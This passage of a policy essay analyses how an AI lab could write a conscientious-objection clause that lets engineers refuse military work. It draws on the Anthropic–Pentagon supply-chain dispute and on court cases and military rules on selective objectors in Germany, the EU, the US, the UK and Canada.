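In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Both arguments could stop holding as models improve and legislatures pass laws. But greater accuracy will not change the mind of an engineer who thinks it wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill. A refusal clause should therefore not tie its list of uses to what the technology can do this year.

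At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

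The department used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official views on AI and had denied it a fair procedure. She accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, but it had gone much further by trying to cut Anthropic off from all federal agencies and defence contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

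In the other case, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had found no good basis for that fear, partly because Anthropic had no access to the model once it was running on a national security system.

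The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

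The dispute is a poor model for a staff right in one respect, because Anthropic controlled the limits and its staff did not. The limits gave no protection to an Anthropic engineer who objected to offensive cyber operations, since the policy allowed that work. The company could also have traded away the last two limits, as it had offered to do with most of the others.

It may still make labs more nervous about granting such a right. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) reproduces an April order in which the D.C. Circuit described Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses as the "impetus" for the designation. A lab could reasonably wonder how the Pentagon would treat a supplier whose engineers can individually refuse work. But those engineers would not be changing what the customer may do with the model.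 And someone who openly declines a project and moves to another team is surely a smaller sabotage risk than someone who has to work on it against her conscience.

### Lawful uses and elected governments

The Pentagon's supporters object more broadly that voters elect a government, which decides which lawful uses of AI the country needs, and that nobody elected the engineers. Trump put it crudely when he accused Anthropic of trying to "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars". Thayer (2026) made a more careful argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He wrote that Lin had paid too little attention to the uncertainty the armed forces face when a supplier they depend on "reserves control over lawful military uses".

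This is a serious objection to any trigger that covers lawful work, which means a named customer, a named contract or a kind of use. A drafter could avoid the objection by allowing refusal only when a use is illegal, but then the clause would protect almost none of the people asking for it, since Google's contract already limits the Pentagon to lawful purposes.

The better answer is that declining to do something is different from forbidding it. Thayer himself accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Amodei conceded that the department "makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. An engineer who refuses a project claims even less than Anthropic did, because her employer has signed the contract, the ministry can use the model for everything the contract permits, and a colleague can do her share of the work. An election gives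 a government authority to decide what its army does, but does not normally entitle it to a particular civilian's labour. Democracies that have used conscription have often exempted objectors.

This answer fails if nobody else can do the work, for instance when the only three people who can maintain a system that soldiers rely on all refuse on the same day. A clause can deal with that by requiring notice and a handover for systems already in use, while letting staff refuse new work at once. It should also limit the right to a person's own labour. An engineer who secretly weakens a model, or blocks a colleague's access to it, is trying to control what the government can do, and Thayer's objection applies fully to her.

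The Defense Production Act is the hardest case because a government using it would no longer be an ordinary customer that can go elsewhere. Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic but did not do so. If a government compelled a lab to supply a model, the lab could no longer decline. It could still choose which engineers to put on the work, and a refusal clause would govern that choice.

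## Deciding how close the work must be to the use

The Canadian motions did not distinguish between military jobs. The wording that the Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration discussed in December 2007 covered people who had "refused or left military service related to" the war, so an army cook would have qualified as easily as a machine-gunner. That worked for soldiers because a cook who is ordered to deploy knows which war he is helping. An AI engineer gets no such order, so whoever drafts her refusal clause has to decide how much work counts as taking part.

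Phillip McDowell, the former US Army sergeant who testified at that meeting, had done a support job himself. In Iraq he ran communications for an infantry battalion on a small base north of Baghdad. The battalion's patrols brought back detainees, who lay tied up and hooded outside the commander's office for a day or longer. Soldiers had to let them use the washroom but would not untie their hands or take off the hoods. McDowell does not seem to have handled the detainees, yet he told the committee he felt "very connected to those crimes", because the commander "couldn't do that without my job".

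If he meant that the abuse would have stopped without him personally, he was probably wrong, since the army would have sent another communications sergeant. But the battalion did need somebody in that job, and he was doing it. Andrew Telegdi, a Liberal MP, had pointed out earlier in the meeting that Canada was revoking people's citizenship for having served as interpreters in war. A government that punishes people for support work can hardly say that such work is too remote from the crime for anyone to refuse it.

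### Major Pfaff's software

The court case closest to an AI engineer's position is that of Florian Pfaff, a major in the German armed forces. He refused to work on a piece of software because he objected to one particular war, though not to military service in general.

In April 2003, soon after the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, Pfaff refused to keep developing the program because he believed that the war was illegal and that his software might help Germany support it. Germany had declined to join the invasion, but it let American military aircraft cross its territory, guarded US bases so that American troops could leave for Iraq, and took part in NATO reconnaissance flights over Turkey, according to DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* (2005).

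Before giving the order, Pfaff's disciplinary superior told him that he could not rule out such a use, Hebeler recounts in *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten*. The superior would not discuss whether the war was legal. Pfaff also took his worries to a military chaplain, an army doctor and the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, but the order stood.

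Accounts differ on what the software did. Schultz's *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?* describes it as a program for a weapons system. Matsuura's (松浦) *軍人の良心と言論の自由に関する覚書* identifies it as SASPF, which was meant to make the Bundeswehr's routine business more efficient. *HU macht Radio*, from the German civil-liberties group Humanistische Union, also names SASPF. The Week's *A soldier’s right to disobey* describes software for integrating the forces' computer networks, which sounds more like an administrative system than a weapon. The software was therefore probably SASPF, and this makes the case more useful to AI labs, because such software helps with nearly everything an army does, and very little of what the Bundeswehr did in 2003 had any bearing on Iraq.

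In February 2004 a military court demoted Pfaff to captain. He appealed, and so did the Bundeswehr's lawyer, who wanted him dismissed from the service. On 21 June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him, in case 2 WD 12.04, and confirmed his rank of major. According to Hebeler, no court had previously ruled that an order did not bind a soldier because obeying it would violate his freedom of conscience. Pfaff had not applied for conscientious objector status, and the court held that he did not need to.

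The judges used the standard German definition of a decision of conscience. Such a decision is a serious moral one, about good and evil, that a person in a particular situation feels absolutely bound to follow and could not go against without grave inner distress. A court looks for evidence that the decision is serious, deep and binding on the person who made it. Schultz explains that the court does not judge whether the decision is right.

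Pfaff did not have to prove that anyone would use his software for the war. *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden und der Freiheit zum Ungehorsam* (Narr, 2006), a pamphlet for a campaigning group, reprints passages in which the judges accepted that he refused because he feared his own "Verstrickung", or entanglement, in the war. The judges did not set out a separate test of participation, but their reasoning implies that the refuser must seriously believe the work may draw him into the war, and that his employer must be unable to dispel the fear.

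The court also required a soldier to raise his conflict of conscience promptly, and not at a moment chosen to cause trouble. It required his superiors to take the conflict seriously and tell him as much as they could about the relevant facts. According to *Germany v. N* (Baudisch, 2006), Pfaff's superiors had not done so, and the court held that they should have offered him tasks unrelated to the war.

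### Whether the war had to be illegal

The judges devoted almost thirty pages of a 126-page judgment to the legality of the war. They had "grave concerns" under international law because, in their view, neither the Security Council's resolutions nor the right of self-defence could justify the invasion. They had similar concerns about Germany's help. But Schultz points out that their position was less clear-cut than it first appears, and that these remarks were not a binding part of the decision. Narr, who admired the judgment, regretted that they had not plainly condemned the German government.

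Hebeler thinks they should have left the subject out. If the test is whether Pfaff's conscience bound him, his beliefs about the war matter whether or not a court agrees with them. Even a far-fetched legal opinion can cause a real moral conflict. A reasonable opinion only makes the conflict easier to believe.

Baudisch summarises the ruling differently, as protecting a soldier from work for a war he "reasonably believed to be illegal". The two readings would give different results in an AI lab. Suppose an engineer refuses to work on a hospital scheduling tool because she sincerely but wrongly thinks the army uses it to select targets. On Hebeler's reading she might still qualify, although her mistake would make her harder to believe. If her belief has to be reasonable, she would probably lose once the company showed her what the tool does. A clause should require a reasonable belief about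 the facts, because the company can correct a factual mistake without judging anybody's morals.

### The defence ministry's objections

According to The Week's summary, a commentator in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* took the ruling to mean that soldiers could refuse anything that might even indirectly help a war they did not believe in. The defence ministry wanted a much narrower rule and wrote guidance for the Bundeswehr's legal advisers.

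Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007), which is hostile to the ministry, gives the fullest account of the guidance. The ministry argued that the feared consequences had to have a certain degree of probability, and that the mere possibility of a future burden on the conscience was not enough. It denied that Pfaff had made a genuine decision of conscience. It also pointed out that no competent international body had ruled the war illegal, and that professional soldiers accept tighter limits on their freedom when they volunteer.

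Another of the ministry's arguments resembles Justice Mactavish's ruling in the Hinzman case that a war's legality mattered only for those who plan or direct it. Left-wing MPs quoted the guidance as saying that only people with influence over political decisions can violate the ban on the use of force. In June 2006 the ministry complained that the MPs had quoted it out of context, and it declined to say whether the war was legal, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Leitfaden der Bundeswehr zum Umgang mit Gewissensentscheidungen* (2006). A refusal clause based on this idea would exclude almost every engineer, since engineers do not decide which wars a customer fights. Seniority may be a sensible way to decide whom to prosecute for starting a war, but a junior person can still have a strong moral reason not to help with one.

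The ministry's best point is its demand for some degree of probability that the work will help with the war. Almost any work for an army might help with a particular war, so a rule that allows refusal over any possible use has no obvious limit. But Pfaff's superiors could find out much more easily than he could where the software would be used. If the refuser has to prove that a use is probable, an employer gains by telling staff as little as possible. A fairer rule would require some probability but make the employer provide the facts, and let the employee refuse if the employer will not or cannot provide them.

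Hebeler thought the alarm about the ruling was overdone. A soldier still has to show credibly that he has a serious conflict of conscience, which is not easy, and in Hebeler's view Pfaff won mainly because of poor personnel management. Nobody seems to have even checked whether the Bundeswehr could give Pfaff a different job.

The same court still cites the case. In March 2025 it accepted that a soldier's conscience can sometimes outweigh an order, but it ruled against a navy petty officer who had refused a Covid-19 vaccination. In *Entfernung aus dem Dienstverhältnis; wiederholte Verweigerung von Befehlen zu COVID-19-Impfung* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025), the court held that distress of conscience does not include worry about one's own health or a view about what is politically or economically sensible, however earnestly held. An engineer who thought a military contract was bad business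 would have no claim under that definition.

### A mechanic, a steelworker and two midwives

Other courts have given the objector less say over what counts as taking part. Andre Shepherd, an American soldier, serviced helicopters near Tikrit in 2004 and 2005 and did no fighting. When the army ordered him back to Iraq, he left his unit in Germany, and in 2008 he applied for asylum there. EU law protects people who face punishment for refusing military service that would include war crimes, and a German court asked whether this protection could cover a mechanic.

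Support staff can qualify for refugee status if it is reasonably likely that their tasks would provide "indispensable support" to the preparation or execution of war crimes, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the conditions in which a third-country national* (2015). The Asylum Law Database's *CJEU* entry on the case quotes a further requirement, that the tasks could lead "sufficiently directly and reasonably plausibly" to participation in them. Shepherd, the applicant, also had to show that the crimes were highly likely and that refusing to serve was his only way to avoid taking part in them. The court left the German judges to apply these tests to his case.

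Just Security warned that "indispensable" might be a high standard to meet, and the word could refer either to a job or to the person doing it. Helicopters need mechanics to keep flying, but not any particular mechanic. If the word refers to the job, Shepherd has a good argument, and so would McDowell. If it refers to the individual, hardly anyone in a large organisation qualifies. An AI lab should avoid the word because of this ambiguity, and also because it would give the weakest right to refuse to engineers whom many colleagues could replace, although the company could most easily excuse them.

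The US Supreme Court took almost the opposite approach in *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981). Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in an Indiana foundry that made sheet steel for industry. When his employer closed the foundry, it moved him to a department that made tank turrets. Its other departments all made weapons too, so he asked to be laid off. The company refused, he quit, and Indiana denied him unemployment benefits.

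Thomas had testified that he could in good conscience make steel that others might later turn into weapons. The state's highest court thought his beliefs confused, and another Jehovah's Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with making turrets. But the Supreme Court ruled for Thomas, eight to one. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Thomas had drawn a line and that it was not for judges to call it unreasonable.

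So in the court's view, the believer decides when the work is too close to the use. But the ruling protected only religious beliefs, and it concerned a state benefit, not a right to stay in the job. Thomas was willing to make a material with many uses but not a part designed for a weapon, and a drafter may find that distinction more useful than the court's deference to it.

The UK Supreme Court drew the narrowest line, in *Greater Glasgow Health Board v. Doogan* (2014). The Abortion Act 1967 says that nobody has a duty to "participate in any treatment" under the Act to which they conscientiously object. Mary Doogan and Concepta Wood, two Catholic midwives who co-ordinated a labour ward, did not have to carry out abortions, but they also objected to assigning, supervising and supporting the staff who did. A Scottish appeal court agreed with them, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned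 that decision.

Lady Hale held that participating means taking part in a "hands-on" way. She thought Parliament probably did not have in mind the many administrative and managerial tasks connected with an abortion. Hospital caterers and cleaners help make the treatment possible, but nobody would say they take part in it. She held that the right to refuse covered the medical and nursing care from the drugs that induce labour to the end of the delivery, not just a single act, so a midwife could refuse even ordinary nursing during that time.

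German law has a standard between these extremes for conscripts who object to all armed service. Humanistische Union's *Kriegsdienstverweigerung kein Grundrecht wie jedes andere auch* explains, in discussing a Constitutional Court ruling, that the state may not assign them any task that is directly connected with the use of weapons of war, "given the state of weapons technology at the time". The reference to technology would suit an AI clause. Work on language models had no direct connection with weapons when the models could barely write a paragraph, but it may have one now that armies use these models to help select targets.

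### Working on every use at once

In all these cases, the employer could divide up the work. The foundry could in principle have sent one batch of steel to a tank factory and another to a bridge builder, and let Thomas work on the steel for the bridge. Work on a general-purpose model can't be divided this way, because an improvement to the model reaches every customer.

A researcher who refuses to contribute to an army's use of the model has to stop working on it altogether. Her objection may be selective, since she would willingly improve the model for a hospital, but her employer cannot excuse her from one use without excusing her from all the others, so it could only move her to a different kind of work. Pfaff's superiors had an easier task because the Bundeswehr had plenty of jobs unrelated to Iraq.

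Even the people who run a lab may not know how a customer has used its model. During the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, reportedly ran on Claude at the time. In June 2026 The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He said that a human makes the final decision.

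If Anthropic's chief executive does not know, an engineer there is unlikely to find out. This makes both sides of the German argument hard to apply. If it is enough that nobody can rule out a use, everyone who works on the model may refuse, probably for as long as a military customer has it. If an engineer has to show that a particular use is probable, almost nobody can, because the evidence is on a classified network and even a lab that wanted to help might have none to show her.

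Timing adds to the difficulty. Pfaff knew about the war when he refused to continue working on his program. An AI researcher may finish her work months before a customer signs a contract. A right to refuse would then let her decline the next task, but not remove her earlier work from the model.

### Five engineers and four tests

Suppose a lab sells one general-purpose model to the public and to a defence ministry, which uses it on a classified network to propose targets. Five of the lab's engineers object to helping anyone choose whom to kill:

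- The pretraining engineer works on the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text and other data.
- The serving engineer writes the software that runs the model for every customer.
- The safety engineer trains the model to turn down dangerous requests and behave reliably.
- The fine-tuning engineer gives the model extra training on the ministry's own data, so that it gets better at the ministry's tasks.
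- The integration engineer works at a military site, where she connects the model to the ministry's systems.

The table assumes that all five are sincere. To compare the tests fairly, it replaces the war crimes in Shepherd's case with the choice of targets and leaves out the American court's restriction to religious beliefs.

| Engineer | Pfaff: a serious fear of involvement that the employer cannot dispel | Shepherd: indispensable and fairly direct support | Thomas: the objector draws the line | Doogan: hands-on tasks only |
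|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes, because nobody can rule out the use | Probably not; the work is essential but not direct | She decides; her work resembles the steel | No |
| Serving infrastructure | Yes, for the same reason | Probably not, unless she works on the ministry's own installation | She decides; her work resembles the steel | No |
| Safety training | Yes, if she can explain why making the model safer troubles her | Probably not, unless the ministry could not use the model without it | She decides; her work resembles neither the steel nor the turret | No |
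| Customer fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, if the training improves target selection | She decides; her work resembles the turret | No, because she builds the tool but does not use it |
| On-site integration | Yes | Yes, if she connects the model to the targeting system | She decides; her work resembles the turret | Only if she helps to run it on real targets |

A German court might not go as far as the table suggests for the pretraining engineer, because Pfaff's software was for the armed forces and most of her model's users are civilians. But if the test is a serious fear that the employer cannot dispel, it is hard to see where the right to refuse would stop.

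The *Doogan* test gives the oddest result, because the fine-tuning engineer has no right to refuse even though she may do more than anyone else at the lab to make the model good at choosing targets. The test requires hands-on involvement, which suits medical staff who treat patients directly but not engineers, who mostly build things for other people to use. A drafter could keep the hands-on rule but apply it to "building or adapting a system that chooses targets", so that the fine-tuning and integration engineers would both qualify.

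The safety engineer's work may prevent the model from making mistakes that kill civilians, so by refusing it she could make the outcome she fears more likely. But making the model more reliable also lets an army use it more often. Reasonable people could disagree about which effect matters more, and a manager should not be able to reject her claim just because her job title includes the word "safety".

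### Drawing the line at work done for the use

Thomas's distinction between steel and turrets is probably the best starting point for an AI lab. An engineer could refuse work that the lab does wholly or partly for a listed use, or for a customer whose contract permits that use, but not work that the lab would do in the same way if that customer did not exist. The lab's plans and contracts show why it assigned the work, so nobody would need to know what happens on the classified network.

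This rule would cover the fine-tuning engineer and the integration engineer. If the company said that a piece of customer work had nothing to do with targeting, it would have to show the engineer why, and she could refuse the work if it couldn't. The rule keeps the most useful part of the Pfaff ruling, the employer's duty to provide the facts, without extending the right to refuse to everyone who works on the model.

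The serving engineer would normally have to continue her usual work, but she could refuse to adapt her software for the ministry's network. The safety engineer could refuse to train a version of the model that no longer turns down requests to select targets. Both engineers would keep their ordinary jobs and give up only the work done for the ministry.

The pretraining engineer would have no right to refuse, which is a weakness. She may contribute more to the model's military value than the colleague who installs it, and may feel as responsible as McDowell did for what others do with her work. But the lab cannot excuse her from the military use alone, so a right to refuse would in practice let her stop doing the company's core work and keep her salary. Some companies may agree to that, especially if she is hard to replace, but a clause meant for all staff probably cannot promise it.

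A company could also try to get round the rule by adding the ministry's data to the main training run and calling the work general. The words "wholly or partly" are meant to prevent this. A pretraining engineer asked to prepare target photographs for that run could refuse, even though the finished model would also write letters for hospitals.

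## Deciding who may claim, and testing sincerity

When an engineer refuses work that a clause covers, her employer may answer that she chose the job and can leave it. The Iraq resisters met the same objection. In wmtc's *let them stay* (2007), a campaigner at the December 2007 hearing described it as one of the Conservatives' two central points.

In the 2008 debate, Ed Komarnicki, the immigration minister's parliamentary secretary, said the courts had ruled that someone who volunteers and later develops an objection is not entitled to refugee protection (openparliament.ca). He overstated the ruling, because the soldiers had lost their appeals for not seeking protection at home first. But the moral argument does not depend on the ruling, since an employer can reasonably expect people to do the job they are paid for.

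The objection applies more strongly to AI engineers. They can resign, as turntrout did from Google DeepMind, whereas a soldier who deserts commits a crime. Few AI researchers took their jobs to escape poverty, but Olivia Chow told the House that many resisters had enlisted for that reason. Kimberly Rivera had been working at Wal-Mart and joined the army for the pay, training and health care, according to openparliament.ca.

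Engineers at AI labs can more plausibly say that the terms changed after they joined, as happened to Phillip McDowell when the army recalled him. A lab can change what an engineer's work is for, although it can't recall her once she has left.

Suppose three engineers at Google object to helping the Pentagon choose targets. The first joined in 2022, when the company still published its pledge on weapons, so she has a good claim that the terms changed. The second joined in the summer of 2025, after Google had dropped the pledge but before it agreed to the classified deal. Her claim is weaker because she knew such work was possible, though not that it was coming. The third joined in June 2026, when the deal had been in the news for weeks. She can claim that the terms changed only if Google later extends the work to something new. All three should object reasonably soon after they learn of the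 change.

The third engineer could still say that she has changed her mind. Employers may find that claim less appealing, but armies accept it. The American rule even rejects some applicants because they already held their objection when they joined and didn't declare it. Gay Anne Broughton, who spoke for the Quakers at the 2007 hearing, told the Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration that conscience most often develops through experience.

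The volunteer objection therefore justifies asking more of people who knew what they were joining, but not excluding them. A lab could tell recruits which of the listed uses its contracts already permit. An engineer who joined knowing this could still refuse later, but she would have to explain what had changed in the work or in her views.

Bill C-440 covered both volunteers and conscripts. A lab could similarly give the right of refusal to anyone it assigns to the work, including contractors, because the type of contract doesn't change the moral problem.

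### What Canada asks of its own soldiers

Colleen Beaumier, a Liberal who had strongly opposed the Iraq war, asked the 2007 witnesses how Canada should treat its own soldiers if they came home from Afghanistan and said they were conscientious objectors. McDowell and the resisters' lawyer, Jeffry House, both replied that, as they understood it, the Canadian Forces could reassign such soldiers.

Under *DAOD 5516-2, Conscientious Objection* (2015), the Canadian Armed Forces order now in force, a member must object to war in general or to carrying and using weapons to qualify. An objection to a particular conflict does not count, nor does one based on government policy or the member's political beliefs. Members can use a conscientious objection only to ask to leave the forces, not to get a religious accommodation or a transfer to another occupation.

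This order replaced an earlier one, but Justice Mactavish had already observed in 2006 that Canadian soldiers had no right to refuse a particular war. The MPs who voted for the motions were asking Canada to give foreigners something it did not give its own troops. That was not necessarily hypocritical, but it was much easier than giving Canadian soldiers the same right, because Canada's army would not have lost any soldiers. A lab that adopts a refusal clause is in the position of the army that loses the soldier, so the Canadian votes are weak evidence of how willing an employer would be to accept that loss.

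The procedure itself is fairly simple. The member marks "Conscientious Objection" on the ordinary release form, attaches any evidence, and gives it to the commanding officer, who can consult a chaplain. The officer either decides the request or sends a recommendation to a higher authority. To judge whether the objection is genuine, they must consider nine factors, where they apply:

1. the nature of the objection
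2. the member's general credibility
3. the credibility of anyone who supports the claim
4. the timing and circumstances of the request
5. family background and upbringing
6. religious or moral study and training
7. religious affiliation and observance
8. what strengthened or changed the member's beliefs
9. how consistent the member's conduct is with those beliefs.

A member who loses can file a grievance, complain to the ombudsman or apply for release on other grounds.

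For an AI lab, the fourth, eighth and ninth factors are the most useful. If an engineer objects the day after her manager rejects her request for a more interesting project, the timing is at least suspicious. Factors five to seven are riskier because a churchgoer can offer more evidence for them than an equally sincere atheist, and because few people want to discuss their upbringing with their employer.

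The interim rules are better than the rest of the order. While a request is under review, the forces must not assign duties that conflict directly with the objection, "to the extent that the requirements of service allow". A trainee must stop training at once. If a member files a grievance against a refusal, the commanding officer must assign duties that do not conflict directly, with no exception for the needs of the service. But if the member applies during an operation, the final decision can wait until the operation is over. A lab should not copy the exception for operations, because a project could easily finish before anybody decided whether the engineer had to work on it.

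### The American rule

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 1300.06, Conscientious Objectors* (2017) also excludes selective objectors. An applicant must oppose "war in any form", so someone who wants to choose which war to fight in does not qualify. But the two countries handle claims differently in several ways.

| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What the objector can get | Release only | Discharge or non-combatant duties |
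| Who examines the claim | The member's own commanding officer | An officer outside the applicant's chain of command, who holds a hearing |
| Proof | A genuine objection, judged on the nine factors | Clear and convincing evidence of a "firm, fixed, sincere, and deeply held" belief |
| Duties during the review | None in direct conflict with the objection, if service needs allow | Those that conflict least, as far as practicable; transfer orders still apply |

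American applicants can bring a lawyer at their own expense, question witnesses and reply to the investigator's report. They must also see a mental health professional and a chaplain, who reports on their sincerity and cannot promise confidentiality. A lab would do well to copy the independent investigator and leave out the chaplain and the psychiatric evaluation.

The instruction's treatment of politics is also more sensible. A belief that rests solely on policy or political views does not qualify, but the department cannot reject an applicant simply because his objection affects his views on the country's foreign policy. This matters because most people who object to a military contract on moral grounds will also have opinions about the government that signed it.

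### Why the Supreme Court rejected selective objection

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the most careful defence of excluding selective objectors in *Gillette v. United States* (1971). Guy Gillette refused to report for military service during the Vietnam War. According to a brief on the case, he was willing to fight in defence of the country or in a peacekeeping war sponsored by the United Nations. The court heard his case with that of Louis Negre, a Catholic soldier who believed that fighting in an unjust war was taking part in murder.

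Both men argued that the draft law violated the First Amendment by exempting only people who opposed all war. They lost, with eight justices against them, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia notes. Justice Thurgood Marshall held that the law did not prefer any religion, because Congress had good secular reasons for the limit:

- Conscription has to be fair. If some people must fight while others stay at home, the decisions about who goes must be consistent.
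- An objection to one war can rest on almost any belief, and it is more likely than not to be political. Officials would struggle to separate political objections from conscientious ones.
- Events can change a belief that a particular war is unjust.
- Applicants might do better if their views resembled conventional religion, so the wider exemption could itself lead to religious discrimination.

Marshall also warned that if people thought the choice of who fought was capricious, they would become bitter and less willing to serve. But he held only that Congress could deny selective objectors an exemption, so the ruling doesn't stop a legislature or a company from granting them one.

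Justice William O. Douglas dissented. He thought the First Amendment protected conscience as well as religion, and that a man who objected only to unjust wars deserved the same treatment as one who objected to all wars. In Negre's case, he pointed out that Catholic teaching may require a person to fight in a just war and forbids fighting in an unjust one. A Catholic therefore has to judge each war for himself, which the draft law did not allow.

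Douglas was right that a selective objector can be just as conscientious as a pacifist. Marshall's practical reasons are harder to dismiss, but not all of them apply to an AI lab. When a lab excuses an engineer, a colleague gets a different assignment, whereas a man excused by a draft board might be replaced by another who had to risk his life. Changing beliefs are also less of a problem, because the engineer can return to the project if the contract changes or she changes her mind. But Marshall's worry about bias applies fully, since a panel at a lab could easily favour an engineer who has read a lot of moral philosophy over one who just knows she could not live with what she had built.

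### Catching insincere claims

Bradley Trost, a Conservative MP, raised the same problem at the 2007 hearing. He came from a Mennonite family and respected conscientious objection, but he wanted objectors to oppose war in general, do alternative service and accept the consequences of their beliefs. According to the Canadian House of Commons transcript, he then asked, "how do we deal with those who are not sincere?"

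House replied that officials winnow out false claims "all the time". They currently ask whether someone objects to all wars, he said, and could just as well ask about a specific one. He also compared war to assault, arguing that it is consistent to refuse to attack people who have done nothing to you and still be willing to defend yourself.

Marshall had in effect answered House 36 years earlier, when he denied that the problem was merely "a commonplace chore of weeding out 'spurious claims'". House was right that an official can catch a liar as easily in one kind of case as in the other, by checking the applicant's story against his conduct. But Marshall was more concerned about honest people whose reasons are partly moral and partly political, and an official cannot sort them just by finding out whether they are telling the truth.

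A lab can avoid most of Marshall's problem by not trying to separate political objections from moral ones. Bill C-440 would have accepted political objections. An employer mainly needs to know whether an engineer seriously believes it would be wrong for her to do the work, which is close to what the German judges asked in Major Pfaff's case. If she does, it should not matter that she also votes against the government.

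Trost's requirement of alternative service is worth borrowing. William Janzen of the Mennonite Central Committee told the same hearing that about 11,000 young men had done such service in Canada during the Second World War. An engineer who offers to take other, equally demanding work gives her employer some evidence that she is not simply avoiding effort.

### The British test for a protected belief

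British law already has a test that partly does this job. The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate against people because of their religion or philosophical beliefs. In *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009), a case about a belief in man-made climate change, the Employment Appeal Tribunal set five conditions for a philosophical belief to qualify:

1. The person must genuinely hold it.
2. It must be a belief, not just an opinion based on the information currently available.
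3. It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
4. It must be reasonably cogent, serious, cohesive and important.
5. It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society, be compatible with human dignity and not conflict with the fundamental rights of others.

The second condition could be difficult for a selective refuser to meet. "Google should not have signed this contract" sounds like an opinion, and new facts about the contract might change it. The belief's narrowness could also count against it. Law & Religion UK's *“Prophetic dreams” as a protected belief* describes a tribunal that rejected a man's claimed belief in dreams and premonitions, noting that narrowly focused beliefs may not qualify if they are parochial.

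An engineer would therefore do better to rely on the general principle behind her refusal, as Negre did. The DeepMind engineer who handed out flyers in the London offices does this in his tribunal claim. His belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes is broad enough to look philosophical, and a tribunal is unlikely to find it unworthy of respect.

*Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026), published by Foxglove, the campaign group that supports the engineer, dates his dismissal to October 2025. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* dates it to September. Google told Computer Weekly that it would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions in line with its policies. The tribunal does not appear to have ruled yet.

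Two appeal decisions from the summer of 2026 have conflicting implications for him. In *University of Bristol v Miller*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a ruling in favour of a professor the university had dismissed over comments on Zionism. According to Brick Court Chambers (2026), the judgment confirms that employees may be protected when they express political beliefs at work, even about Israel and Palestine. Hill Dickinson's *Religion and belief discrimination* (2026) states that an employer that dismisses someone in such a case needs evidence and a proportionate reason beyond protecting its own reputation.

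The other decision favoured the employer. Hornsey, Meyer and Larter (2026) explain in *EAT highlights distinction between a protected belief and manifestation of that belief* that the original tribunal had not properly examined whether the employer acted because of the employee's belief or because of how he expressed it. Google could try to make the same distinction about the flyers.

Even if the engineer wins, his case may do little for people who want to refuse work, because he alleges that Google dismissed him for speaking, not for declining a project. The *Grainger* test helps decide whether the law protects a belief, but passing it does not in itself oblige an employer to excuse anyone from a task. A drafter could borrow the first condition and perhaps the third, but the second would let an employer argue that every objection to a particular contract is only an opinion.

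### Warrants and good standing

A condition that looks reasonable can exclude nearly everyone a rule is meant to help. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2007), Jim Karygiannis's motion originally required that applicants have no criminal record "and/or" no criminal or military warrants against them. As soon as the meeting opened, he asked to remove the words about warrants and said this would make many people in the room very happy. Chow formally moved the change, and the committee agreed.

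Nobody gave a reason at the vote, but it was probably that an army may issue a warrant for a soldier because he has deserted, and the condition would then have disqualified him for what the programme was meant to forgive. Broughton had told the committee that warrants related to desertion should not stop anyone from qualifying.

The committee solved only half of the problem, because applicants still could not have a criminal record. McDowell had explained that a court-martial could leave a deserter with a permanent conviction. A soldier who served his sentence in the United States and then moved to Canada would probably not have qualified, but one who fled before his trial would have. Gillette's opinions about war matched the motion almost exactly, but his conviction for refusing the draft would have ruled him out too.

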